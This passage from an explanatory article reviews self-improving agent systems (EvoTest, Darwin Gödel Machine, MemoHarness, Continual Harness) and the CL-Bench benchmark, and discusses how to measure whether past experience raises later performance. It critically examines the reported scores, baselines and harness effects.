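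μ(a) + β · √(log N / (1 + n(a)))

Here μ(a) is the version's average score so far, n(a) is how many games it has played, N is the total number of games, and β sets how much the rule favours versions with few games. Suppose β is 0.3, a parent has averaged 0.60 over nine games, and a child scored 0.50 in its only game. The values are 0.74 and 0.82, so the child plays again. If it then scores 0.40, its value falls to 0.72, below the parent's 0.75, and the parent returns. (The printed rule compares only the latest version with its children, although the text describes going back to an older one, so the program presumably keeps more versions.)

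These are the scores on the benchmark:

| Method | Detective | Library | Average of the other four games | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| All past transcripts in context | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Reflexion | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| EvoPrompt (prompt evolution) | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| GRPO (weight updates) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
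| EvoTest | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

EvoTest's average is 38% higher than that of EvoPrompt, the strongest prompt-evolution method, and 57% higher than GRPO's. He et al. also report that EvoTest won two games, Detective and Library, and that no other method won any. But nearly three-quarters of EvoTest's lead over EvoPrompt comes from those two games.

The comparison with GRPO is uneven. GRPO trained Qwen3-32B, while EvoTest's actor in this table was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On three of the games where both used Qwen3-32B, EvoTest averaged 0.40 and GRPO 0.31, so the lead shrank to about 30%. Even then, EvoTest used o3 to write its revisions. GRPO also had very little to compare because it played only one game between updates.

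An EvoTest revision took one model call and 20 to 30 seconds, while a GRPO update took five to ten minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Most of the work in EvoTest is playing the games, since 50 games can take 5,500 commands.

The scores come from the same games that the search used, so an agent can do well by memorizing a route. In Library, the first prompt was "Explore systematically and examine objects to make progress." The last one was a list of exact commands worth 24 points, with a warning about security gates that trap the player in an endless series of questions. It also listed places still to explore, so it apparently didn't come from a winning run. The final Detective prompt gave the route to the murderer's hotel room, which is useless for most other games. He and colleagues tried other models as actor and proposer, but they reran the search each time and didn't test whether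 a finished prompt helped a different model or in a different game.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

In EvoTest, a separate model revises the player. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two roles, because its agents write code and their own harness is code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for a language-model agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. (These are not the Zhang and Hu who designed ACE.)

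The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each iteration, the parent examines transcripts of its own test attempts, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench try another 140. Testing in stages saves many attempts, because about half of the children are too broken to edit code.

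The program chooses parents at random from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The version that scored highest on SWE-bench, a test made of real software issues, had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was about a third smaller when the researchers included tasks that had played no part in choosing the agent.

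Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts removed:

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always change the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always change the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is a weak baseline, since one bad change affects everything after it. The second row is a fairer test of whether weaker versions help, and the full method beats it by ten points on SWE-bench and four tasks on Polyglot. The full method averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was repeatable. The alternatives would need repeated runs too before anyone could say how much the archive adds.

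The search made the editing tool more precise, so the agent could view a few lines or replace one piece of text. It also made the agent try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts, which a simpler harness could also make.

Other tests kept the evolved agent's code and changed the benchmark or the model:

| Search | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
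|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there, which is good evidence that it had acquired something general, such as better editing. However, the Polyglot agent's changes hardly helped the two Claude models. The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also partly due to how much the original agent left to fix. Zhang and colleagues made that agent simple on purpose, and a stronger model scored no better with it than the older one.

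A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the researchers say the model use was expensive. At publication, the best agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but behind the best commercial ones.

Later systems changed the parts that Zhang and colleagues had left fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent and its descendants (a clade). This suits a search in which a weak agent may lead to strong ones. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a software issue, which avoids a long search beforehand. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains in several domains.

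### MemoHarness: a different harness for each question

These searches end with one version of the agent for every task. But an extra check of the price units helps with German revenue and wastes a query when the analyst asks how many products the company sells. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, first search for a good general harness and then adjust it to each question. They divide the harness into six parts, shown here with changes that the garden-tool company might try:

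| Part | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Context assembly | Put the list of tables before the question |
| Tool interaction | Retrieve more records per search |
| Generation control | Allow longer answers |
| Orchestration | Plan, run the queries and then review the result |
| Memory management | Remove old query results from the context |
| Output processing | Check that the answer is in euros |

The search begins with a minimal harness and lasts ten rounds. In each round, the program runs a candidate on every training task and compares its answers with the correct ones. It assigns each failure mainly to one of the six parts, using evidence such as error messages and missing files. It stores these diagnoses with the transcripts and draws general patterns from repeated failures. The proposer uses this store to write the next candidate. At the end, the program picks the candidate with the most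 correct answers and uses the number of tokens only to break ties.

For each new question, MemoHarness retrieves similar past successes and failures from the store, along with the general patterns, and adjusts the harness once before the agent starts. It gets no feedback on whether the adjustment worked. The store also stays the same during testing, so the agent doesn't improve from one test task to the next. The company would have to add new transcripts to the store for the agent to keep learning.

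Unlike EvoTest, MemoHarness was tested on tasks left out of its search. On 18 such tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 80.6%, compared with 72.2% for OpenAI's Codex harness with the same model. The difference is about one and a half tasks, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence interval. The score also rose from 90.0% to 96.7% on a programming test and from 60.0% to 76.7% on a financial analysis test.

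The researchers then tested each of the three harnesses on six other benchmarks. Of the 18 scores, eight rose, nine stayed the same and one fell. The two largest gains were from 81.8% to 87.9% on a test of general knowledge and from 70.6% to 76.5% on a software benchmark. These gains would be equivalent to two more successes in 33 tasks and one more in 17, so the tests may have been very small. The results with other models are more encouraging. The harness had evolved with GPT-5.3-Codex, but all six other models scored 4 to 23 points higher with it on Terminal-Bench.

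Running the agent on the 18 tasks cost $6.89, compared with $10.28 for Codex. The $6.89 depends on a discount for text the model has recently processed, which applied to 94% of the input, and it excludes the search, which took roughly 700 attempts on Terminal-Bench alone. Huang and colleagues didn't test the store and the adjustments for each question separately, so the gain could come mostly from the general harness.

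### Continual Harness: revision without starting again

All of these systems need tasks they can restart, but an agent often has only one chance, as when it has to learn an unfamiliar program while using it. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that revises itself during a run. It can edit its prompt, its memory, a library of short programs called skills, and subagents, which are model calls with their own context for particular jobs. A component called the Refiner rereads the raw record of the run and corrects all four, both regularly and after the agent finishes a level or loses.

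This makes the loop much shorter. The system never runs two versions from the same position, so it can't directly compare them to see whether a revision helped. It relies on the Refiner's judgment and on what happens next. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), which gives some protection against mistakes like Claude's on Mt. Moon. Karten acknowledges that misleading evidence can still enter the memory and wants stricter checks.

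In *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald*, the system started with no memory or special tools and reached early and middle stages of the games about as efficiently as a harness that people had built for them. A newer test used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover the rules. Each game has several levels, and the score rewards finishing them in few actions. The comparison was with Hermes, another agent that can save skills, using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

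| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions per completed level, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Continual Harness completed fewer levels than Hermes but used far fewer actions. Saved skills produced 62% of its actions, whereas Hermes kept writing similar programs and throwing them away. However, their different stopping rules exaggerate the gap in actions. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once a level took more than five times as many actions as a person needs, which kept its average low. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions, which raised its action count.

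The score covers the whole run, including exploration, so learning and testing happen on the same games. The later levels are still partly new tasks, because the agent has to apply rules it found earlier to a different layout. Each game had only one run, and Karten doesn't report whether skills from one game helped in another or whether a different model could use them. A run with the Refiner switched off would show how much of the lead came from revision.

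### Can a fixed model keep finding improvements?

The proposer's weights never change in these four systems. A search can only test changes that the proposer writes, so running the loop for longer will hardly help if the model is very unlikely to propose a useful tool. The proposer's quality mattered in EvoTest, where the score on Detective was 0.94 with o3 and 0.68 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Even the best proposer can't discover some facts, such as the analyst's habit of excluding cancelled orders if it never appears in the transcripts.

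Although the proposer's weights stay the same, its later proposals can build on changes the program has saved. Suppose an improvement has three parts, and the proposer has a 10% chance of writing each one. It will write all three at once in about one proposal out of 1,000. If the program saves each part as it appears, the proposer needs about ten attempts per part, or 30 in total. This requires step 5 to keep the first two parts even if they don't yet raise the score, which is the purpose of an archive.

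Two experiments support the reply. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues searched for faster graphics-processor programs, building on saved programs more than halved the best runtime without any training. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives more direct evidence about agents. In one experiment, the original agent made every change, so the search could build on earlier discoveries but the agent making the changes couldn't use them. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full method, and the best scored 39% on SWE-bench rather than 50%. Both used the same model, so better tools seem to have made it better at proposing changes, although this comparison also rests on one run of each method.

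Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at improving itself. A 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, described in *Harness Self-Evolution*, gives a reason to doubt this. It found that how well a model wrote useful harness changes didn't reliably correlate with how well it could benefit from them or how well it did the tasks themselves. A company might therefore do best using one model to propose changes and another as the agent. The EvoTest results from He and colleagues suggest a closer link between general ability and good proposals, but the study compared only four proposers on three games.

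Researchers are also trying to improve the proposer. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains the proposer's weights on which revisions helped a fixed agent, then freezes both models and tests them on kinds of task left out of training. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) changes the criteria for diagnosing failures as the agent's weaknesses change, and reports gains on unseen tasks. Both methods could delay the point at which a search runs out of useful changes, but it is still unclear where that point lies. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their agent would have kept improving after 80 iterations.

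## Measuring whether past experience raises later performance

Suppose the garden-tool company's agent has built on its past work for ten weeks through notes, trained weights or a revised harness, and the share of questions it gets right has risen from 50% to 70%. The company can't tell from these two numbers whether the agent's experience caused the rise.

A high score can come entirely from a model's original training. *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench), by Asawa and colleagues, includes 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet. An agent that remembers earlier hands can learn and exploit these habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) when the harness erased its memory before each hand. GPT-5.4 won about 96 with all the earlier hands in its context. Sonnet played much better, even though it couldn't have learned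 anything about its opponents from earlier hands.

A rising curve is better evidence, but only if the tasks stay equally hard. If the analyst asks simpler questions in the later weeks, the agent's score will rise without any learning. If the tasks get harder, the agent could learn steadily while its score falls. This could happen on *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five sets of 100 linked tasks, each in order of increasing difficulty. The same could happen at the company if the analyst starts to trust the agent with harder questions.

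### A stream with something to learn

To measure whether experience helps, researchers need tasks that let an agent use what it learned from earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues argue that giving an agent the problems from an existing test, such as the AIME mathematics competition, one after another doesn't work, because those problems are independent by design and solving one hardly helps with the next. If the agent didn't improve, it might be a poor learner, or there might have been nothing to learn.

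They therefore set three conditions for a stream. It needs headroom, meaning every agent should start well below the maximum score because the model's original training didn't cover what the agent has to find out. The tasks need a shared hidden structure, such as the layout of a database. And earlier tasks have to give the agent information, such as error messages, from which it can infer that structure.

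In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) took the approach that Asawa and colleagues reject. They turned ten existing datasets, including AIME, university-level science questions and simulated household chores, into streams. They consider it more useful for an agent that has solved one quadratic equation to reuse the formula on the next than to remember the first answer. However, a strong model already knows the formula. Memory improved performance on exam-style questions moderately, as one would expect if the models had little left to learn from such questions.

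*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of stream on coding, research and language tasks. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the garden-tool example, this would mean a question about German prices, then one about cancelled orders, then one that needs both. Its naive streams don't guarantee that later tasks can reuse earlier work.

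Different memory designs performed similarly on the naive streams and differed more clearly on the compositional ones. This makes it harder to interpret the *Evo-Memory* result that a simple method, ExpRAG, outperformed several more complex ones. ExpRAG stores each task with the agent's answer and the feedback, then retrieves the most similar records for the next task. It may be as good as the more complex methods, or some of the streams it was tested on may have contained too little reusable experience for a better memory design to show an advantage.

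A gain on a compositional stream measures how well an agent reuses earlier work when that work is useful, but gives little indication of how often it will be useful in a real company, where last month's work may not help with new questions.

### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

In a stream, the harness should record the agent's score on each task before the agent receives feedback or updates anything. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, from "predictive" and "sequential". Using the earlier notation, in which S_t is everything the harness has kept after task t:

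1. The agent attempts task t using S_{t−1}.
2. The harness records the score r_t.
3. The agent receives any feedback, and the harness updates S_{t−1} to S_t.
4. The agent moves on to task t + 1.

Each task tests the agent before the agent learns from it, so the company doesn't have to set aside separate test questions. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, an agent could score well by repeating the answer it had just received.

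The agent's score on each task depends on the tasks that came before it, so their order matters. Two hard questions at the start may teach the agent a lot or leave it with a wrong belief. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the order between runs where the task stream allows it, and Wei and colleagues measure how much performance changes with the order.

Another method is to give the agent the same hidden test at several points in the stream and never let it learn from that test. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does this with twelve rounds of code repair. A rise in score can't come from easier questions, because the questions stay the same. The hidden tests also cover kinds of repair that the agent isn't currently practising, so they show how learning one kind affects the others. In one comparison, the agent learned the same skills, but the harness varied which tasks it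 could retrieve them for. This alone determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered the overall score.

### Gain and normalised gain

The remaining step is to subtract the score of the stateless baseline. For a single task, the gain is:

g = r(stateful) − r(stateless)

Here r(stateful) is the agent's score with accumulated experience, and r(stateless) is its score with that experience erased. Adding up the gains over a stream gives the total benefit or harm from experience.

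But a gain of 0.20 means something different on a test where the agent could have gained 0.60 than on one where it could have gained 0.25. To compare streams, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r(stateful) − r(stateless)) / (r_max − r(stateless))

All three scores are averages per task, and r_max is the highest average possible. If the agent averages 0.60 with experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0, it has gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, so the normalised gain is 33%. Physics teachers have used the same ratio since the 1990s to compare classes that started with different levels of knowledge.

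The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect, because the denominator is then close to zero:

| Score without experience | Score with experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 | −50% |

Normalised gain is unstable when the baseline is close to 1.0, which is another reason a benchmark needs headroom. With a baseline of 0.98, two more right answers in a hundred move it from −50% to 50%, and with a baseline of 1.0 it is undefined. It also can't exceed 100% but can fall far below −100%. An agent that drops from 0.90 to 0.40 has a normalised gain of −500%, and one such stream would dominate an average over six.

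A poor baseline can make an agent look like a good learner. In CL-Bench's disease-forecasting stream, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain but also the worst total score, −0.78. Predicting the same average survival rate for every group of patients would score zero. The gain was large because the agent had scored −1.58 without its notes. Asawa and colleagues therefore report the score, the gain and the cost together.

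A single score can also fail to show where experience helped. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses machine-learning research projects as tasks and separately measures how earlier projects change the agent's starting point, what it explores and its final result. An agent could start each project from a better design and still finish no higher than its baseline if the baseline had enough time to catch up.

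### The six streams of CL-Bench

CL-Bench has 301 tasks in six streams:

| Stream | Tasks | What an agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Table layout, units and odd codes | Right answers after few queries |
| Software issues | 19 | Where things are in two Python libraries | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those silent now | A correct map of the occupied band |
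| Disease forecasting | 20 | What affects survival, across five differently coded studies | Accurate survival rates for 36 groups |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth and demand by product and city | Small forecast errors |
| Poker | 120 | The opponents' fixed habits | Winnings |

Two of the researchers checked each stream against the three conditions. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review, and the researchers revised the streams in response. The experts reviewed the designs without working through the streams, so their judgement that an agent could learn the material is still partly untested. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is now measuring how well people do on some of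 the streams.

The software stream meets the headroom condition least well. Its issues come from two public libraries, tablib and tenacity, whose code may well have been in the models' training data. A model that can already locate the main files has less to learn from the first few issues.

The database stream is the closest to the garden-tool company's situation. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question. A right answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. They split some dates into year and month columns and erase 30% of the originals. They also add "legacy" to one table's name, delete some of its rows and introduce a replacement table. They tell the agent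 that a migration has happened, but it has to work out which of its earlier findings still hold.

Under this scoring, a right answer scores 0.80 after three queries and 0.93 after one. Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 0.38 with its full history and 0.16 without it. Using two fewer queries per question can't explain that difference. Asawa and colleagues note that the score without history often fell to zero, so experience probably helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers.

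### What the frontier models gained

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness. Some kept the whole history in the context. Others used a notepad that the model kept rewriting, the memory systems Mem0 and ACE, or the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long conversations automatically. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the reported 95% intervals. The last two columns give the leaderboard figures from late November 2026 and the cost of working through all six streams once.

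| Harness | Model | Normalised gain | Leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
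| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |

Keeping the full history, the simplest method, gained the most. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most and gained little. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but the comparison between 25.4% and 8.6% involves two different models. With GPT-5.4 for both methods, Mem0 gained as much as the full history for the same money, and it gained more on the database stream (36% against 24%). The evidence against ACE is stronger, because with the same model it gained less than half as much as the full history and cost over three times as much.

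The averages also combine very different results. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had a normalised gain of 71% on sales forecasting, between 23% and 25% on the database, radio and software streams, 7% on disease forecasting and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting contributes almost half of the headline figure. Just keeping records helps a lot there, because the agent sees only the past year of one store's sales and loses older data unless it has saved them.

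Each figure averages five runs, except for Codex, which the researchers mostly ran only once because of the cost. They ran each stateless baseline only once per stream, and the intervals don't account for variation in the baselines. On disease forecasting, the baselines for GPT-5.4 in its five harnesses ranged from 0.38 to 1.38, even though the model had no history in any of them. The notepad happened to have the highest baseline, and its normalised gain on that stream was about −48%, compared with an average of 19% on the other five. Its overall gain has since doubled on the leaderboard, which is a reason not to rely much on the lower ranks.

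The leaderboard still lists the same twelve systems, with no model newer than April's Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how the current leading models compare.

### Weak memory systems or short streams?

A memory system is most useful when an agent has more experience than fits in its context. CL-Bench streams have at most 120 tasks, and the full-history harness drops earlier text only when the context window overflows. The agent rarely has to choose what to keep, so a memory system that condenses or selects can lose information for little benefit. On this view, the results show only that agents don't need a memory system for a few dozen tasks.

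Keeping the whole history gets more expensive as the stream of tasks grows. If each task adds the same amount of text and the harness sends the whole history once per task, 40 tasks require 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 units of text, and 400 tasks require 80,200, about 98 times as much. Discounts for text that the model has recently processed lower the price, but the history eventually becomes too long for the model's context window.

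The length of the streams can't explain all the failures, though. In the radio stream, an agent needs to remember at most 13 channels, which would fit in a short note. ACE's gain there was 0.017 out of a possible 70, so its playbook held almost nothing useful after 90 scans. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds with no history and 115 with its notepad, so its notes hurt its play much more than they helped. A better design should at least avoid making a good player worse, however short the stream.

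Asawa and colleagues suggest that plain history can beat an agent that edits its own files because the agent may become confident in what it has written down and be slow to revise it. Some of the weakness may also have come from poor note-taking by older models, since newer Claude models with a folder of notes achieved more than half of the available improvement in Anthropic's tests on the database questions.

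Both explanations therefore have some support. The researchers chose streams of moderate length partly to limit the cost, and they leave open whether the full history would still perform best across hundreds or thousands of tasks. A cheap first test would be to run the existing streams with a much smaller context window. If Mem0 then outperformed the full history, stream length would explain much of the current ranking. CL-Bench has also not yet tested any method that updates weights.

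### Learning new things without losing old ones

An agent that learns the new price column after the migration may forget what the other abbreviations mean. Researchers call the ability to learn new information plasticity and the ability to keep using old information stability. Two agents with the same gain can differ in both plasticity and stability.

Asawa and colleagues split the normalised gain using the points where a stream changes, such as a migration or a new poker opponent. For the first task after each change, the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on, so they count the gain on these tasks as stability:

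stability = f · (r_B(stateful) − r_B(stateless)) / (r_max − r(stateless))

B is the set of tasks that open a new part of the stream, r_B is the average score on them, and f is their share of all tasks. Plasticity is the same expression for the remaining tasks, and stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated practice between changes.

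The stability figure is based on very few tasks. In the database stream, B contains only questions 1 and 21, and no agent has any experience to use on question 1, so the result depends on how each system did on question 21 in each run.

The individual failures are easier to interpret. In one sales run, the agent decided from its latest score that it had forecast too many king-size bed frames for New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The next score was slightly lower, so it switched to growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. It reacted to each new score and ignored what years of sales had shown. In one disease study, 28 of the 36 groups could be estimated only from earlier studies. The agent concluded that these groups belonged to some other dataset and gave all 28 the same figures. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, but it could equally count as a failure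 to use old knowledge.

Testing the agent again on earlier tasks is a more direct way to measure stability. Shu and colleagues score a first pass through the stream to measure plasticity, a second pass over the same tasks to measure whether the agent has kept what it learned, and a set of tasks left out of the stream to measure whether the learning generalises. On the left-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered performance, even for designs that had done well on the compositional streams.

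*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), which arranges software issues by project, combines plasticity and stability into one score by taking their harmonic mean. If plasticity P is 0.8 and stability S is 0.4, the score is 2PS / (P + S) = 0.53, which is closer to the weaker of the two. But P is the average success rate on each task just after the agent has processed it, with no stateless baseline subtracted. A strong model that never changes would therefore get a high score, because it would solve most tasks and forget nothing.

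### Testing single rules as well as whole agents

The same principle of predicting first and learning afterwards can be used to decide which notes an agent should trust. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe StepLearn, a system they designed that writes a rule after an informative step. The rule consists of a condition, a recommended action and an expected effect. The agent can use it from the next step onwards, but only within the current attempt. StepLearn also saves a copy in a store of candidate rules that the agent can't see.

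In later attempts, the harness waits for the agent to choose an action of the type that a candidate rule covers. Before carrying it out, the harness fixes the rule's prediction, and afterwards it compares the prediction with what happened. Attempts that helped to produce the rule don't count as evidence, and every other attempt counts at most once. If n attempts have given a clear result and n⁺ of them agree with the rule, the harness makes it available to the agent in future attempts when:

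n⁺ ≥ m and n⁺/n ≥ ρ

Here m is the minimum number of supporting attempts and ρ is the minimum share. The harness keeps checking the rule after that, and can withdraw it if enough evidence builds up against it. The robot memory PhysMem also tests rules before storing them, but it shows them to the model during the tests. StepLearn hides its candidate rules from the agent, so the agent can't act in a way that favours them. But the hidden test checks only whether the predicted effect occurs, and a rule may predict correctly without helping an agent that reads it.

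Zhao and colleagues ran each task five times. They used WebArena-Lite, with 155 web tasks in their version, and ALFWorld, with 134 household tasks in a text simulation. The table gives success rates averaged over all five rounds. The normalised gain compares StepLearn with the version that learns nothing between attempts.

| Test and model | No learning | EvoTest | StepLearn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
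| WebArena-Lite, GPT-5-mini | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 25% |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 44% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% | 80% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% | 65% |

On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini gained 62 points and Qwen gained 22, but Qwen still finished with the higher score. Qwen would be the better choice for the job, though GPT-5-mini's larger gain would be of more interest to someone studying learning.

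These gains don't isolate the benefit of past experience, because StepLearn also learns during each attempt. A stricter baseline would let the agent learn during an attempt but erase its stored rules before each new one. From the second round on, the agent also repeats tasks, so it may benefit from remembering answers. Zhao and colleagues report that StepLearn was already ahead on first attempts in most settings, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

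### One model, two scores

A gain is specific to a particular combination of model and harness, and the harness alone can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unexplained rules, as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves during a game, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

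The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter scored far higher than the Standard harness at every setting and cost less. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", it beat the Standard harness at maximum by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. A widely repeated comparison instead put Sol's Standard harness score next to the 99.9% Astra scored with the Provider Adapter.

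An earlier experiment suggests why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

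OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes. OpenAI's kind of score is more useful to a company choosing a product, while comparing models from different companies requires a common interface. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of score and labels them.

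The 37-point difference between Astra's scores isn't a gain in the sense used here, because both harnesses keep some of the agent's experience. Measuring a gain would require a separate stateless baseline for each harness, with everything erased before each level of a game. The scores also don't show whether an agent improves from one game to the next, since the records last only for the game in progress. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, which shows that it needs little experience of a new game. Testing whether earlier games would help it with later ones would require a stream of games with something in common.

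The garden-tool company has a smaller version of this problem whenever it updates its software. If it switches to a new model in week six, or changes how the harness summarises long sessions, it has to rerun the stateless baseline, because the old baseline came from a different agent.

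## Telling a learned skill from a looked-up answer

Suppose the company reruns the baseline and finds that its agent answers 31 of 40 questions correctly with its notes and 20 without them. The notes help, but the gain would be the same whether the agent got the 11 extra answers by copying totals from earlier weeks, by applying what it knows about German prices to new questions, or by some of each.

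### How far an improvement carries

Transfer, meaning better performance on tasks that differ from those the agent learned on, is a matter of degree:

| Later task | Example at the garden-tool company | What a gain there shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | "How much did German customers spend in March?", asked a second time | The agent has kept the answer or a way to get it |
| A near-duplicate | The same question in different words | It can find the right record when the wording differs |
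| A new task with the same rule | Which product earned the most in Germany in April | It has kept something that holds beyond the original question |
| A task whose rule has changed | A question about German revenue after the conversion to euros | It checks whether what it knows still holds |
| A different environment | A question about a supplier's database, with other tables and units | It has learned a general habit, such as looking at sample rows |

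A looked-up answer is a stored result that fits one task, while a skill works on tasks the agent hasn't met. Memory and weights can each hold either kind. An agent looks up the note "German prices are in cents" in memory, yet the note helps with questions nobody has asked before. Weights can hold bare answers, such as the access codes that Song and colleagues trained into a model.

Looking up answers is fine when a task repeats. If the analyst needs the March total every week, copying it saves queries and avoids new mistakes. The improvement is misleading only when it is reported as general learning. EvoTest's scores, for example, show that its agents can master a game they replay, but they don't show that the agents got better at adventure games in general.

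### Splitting one gain into two parts

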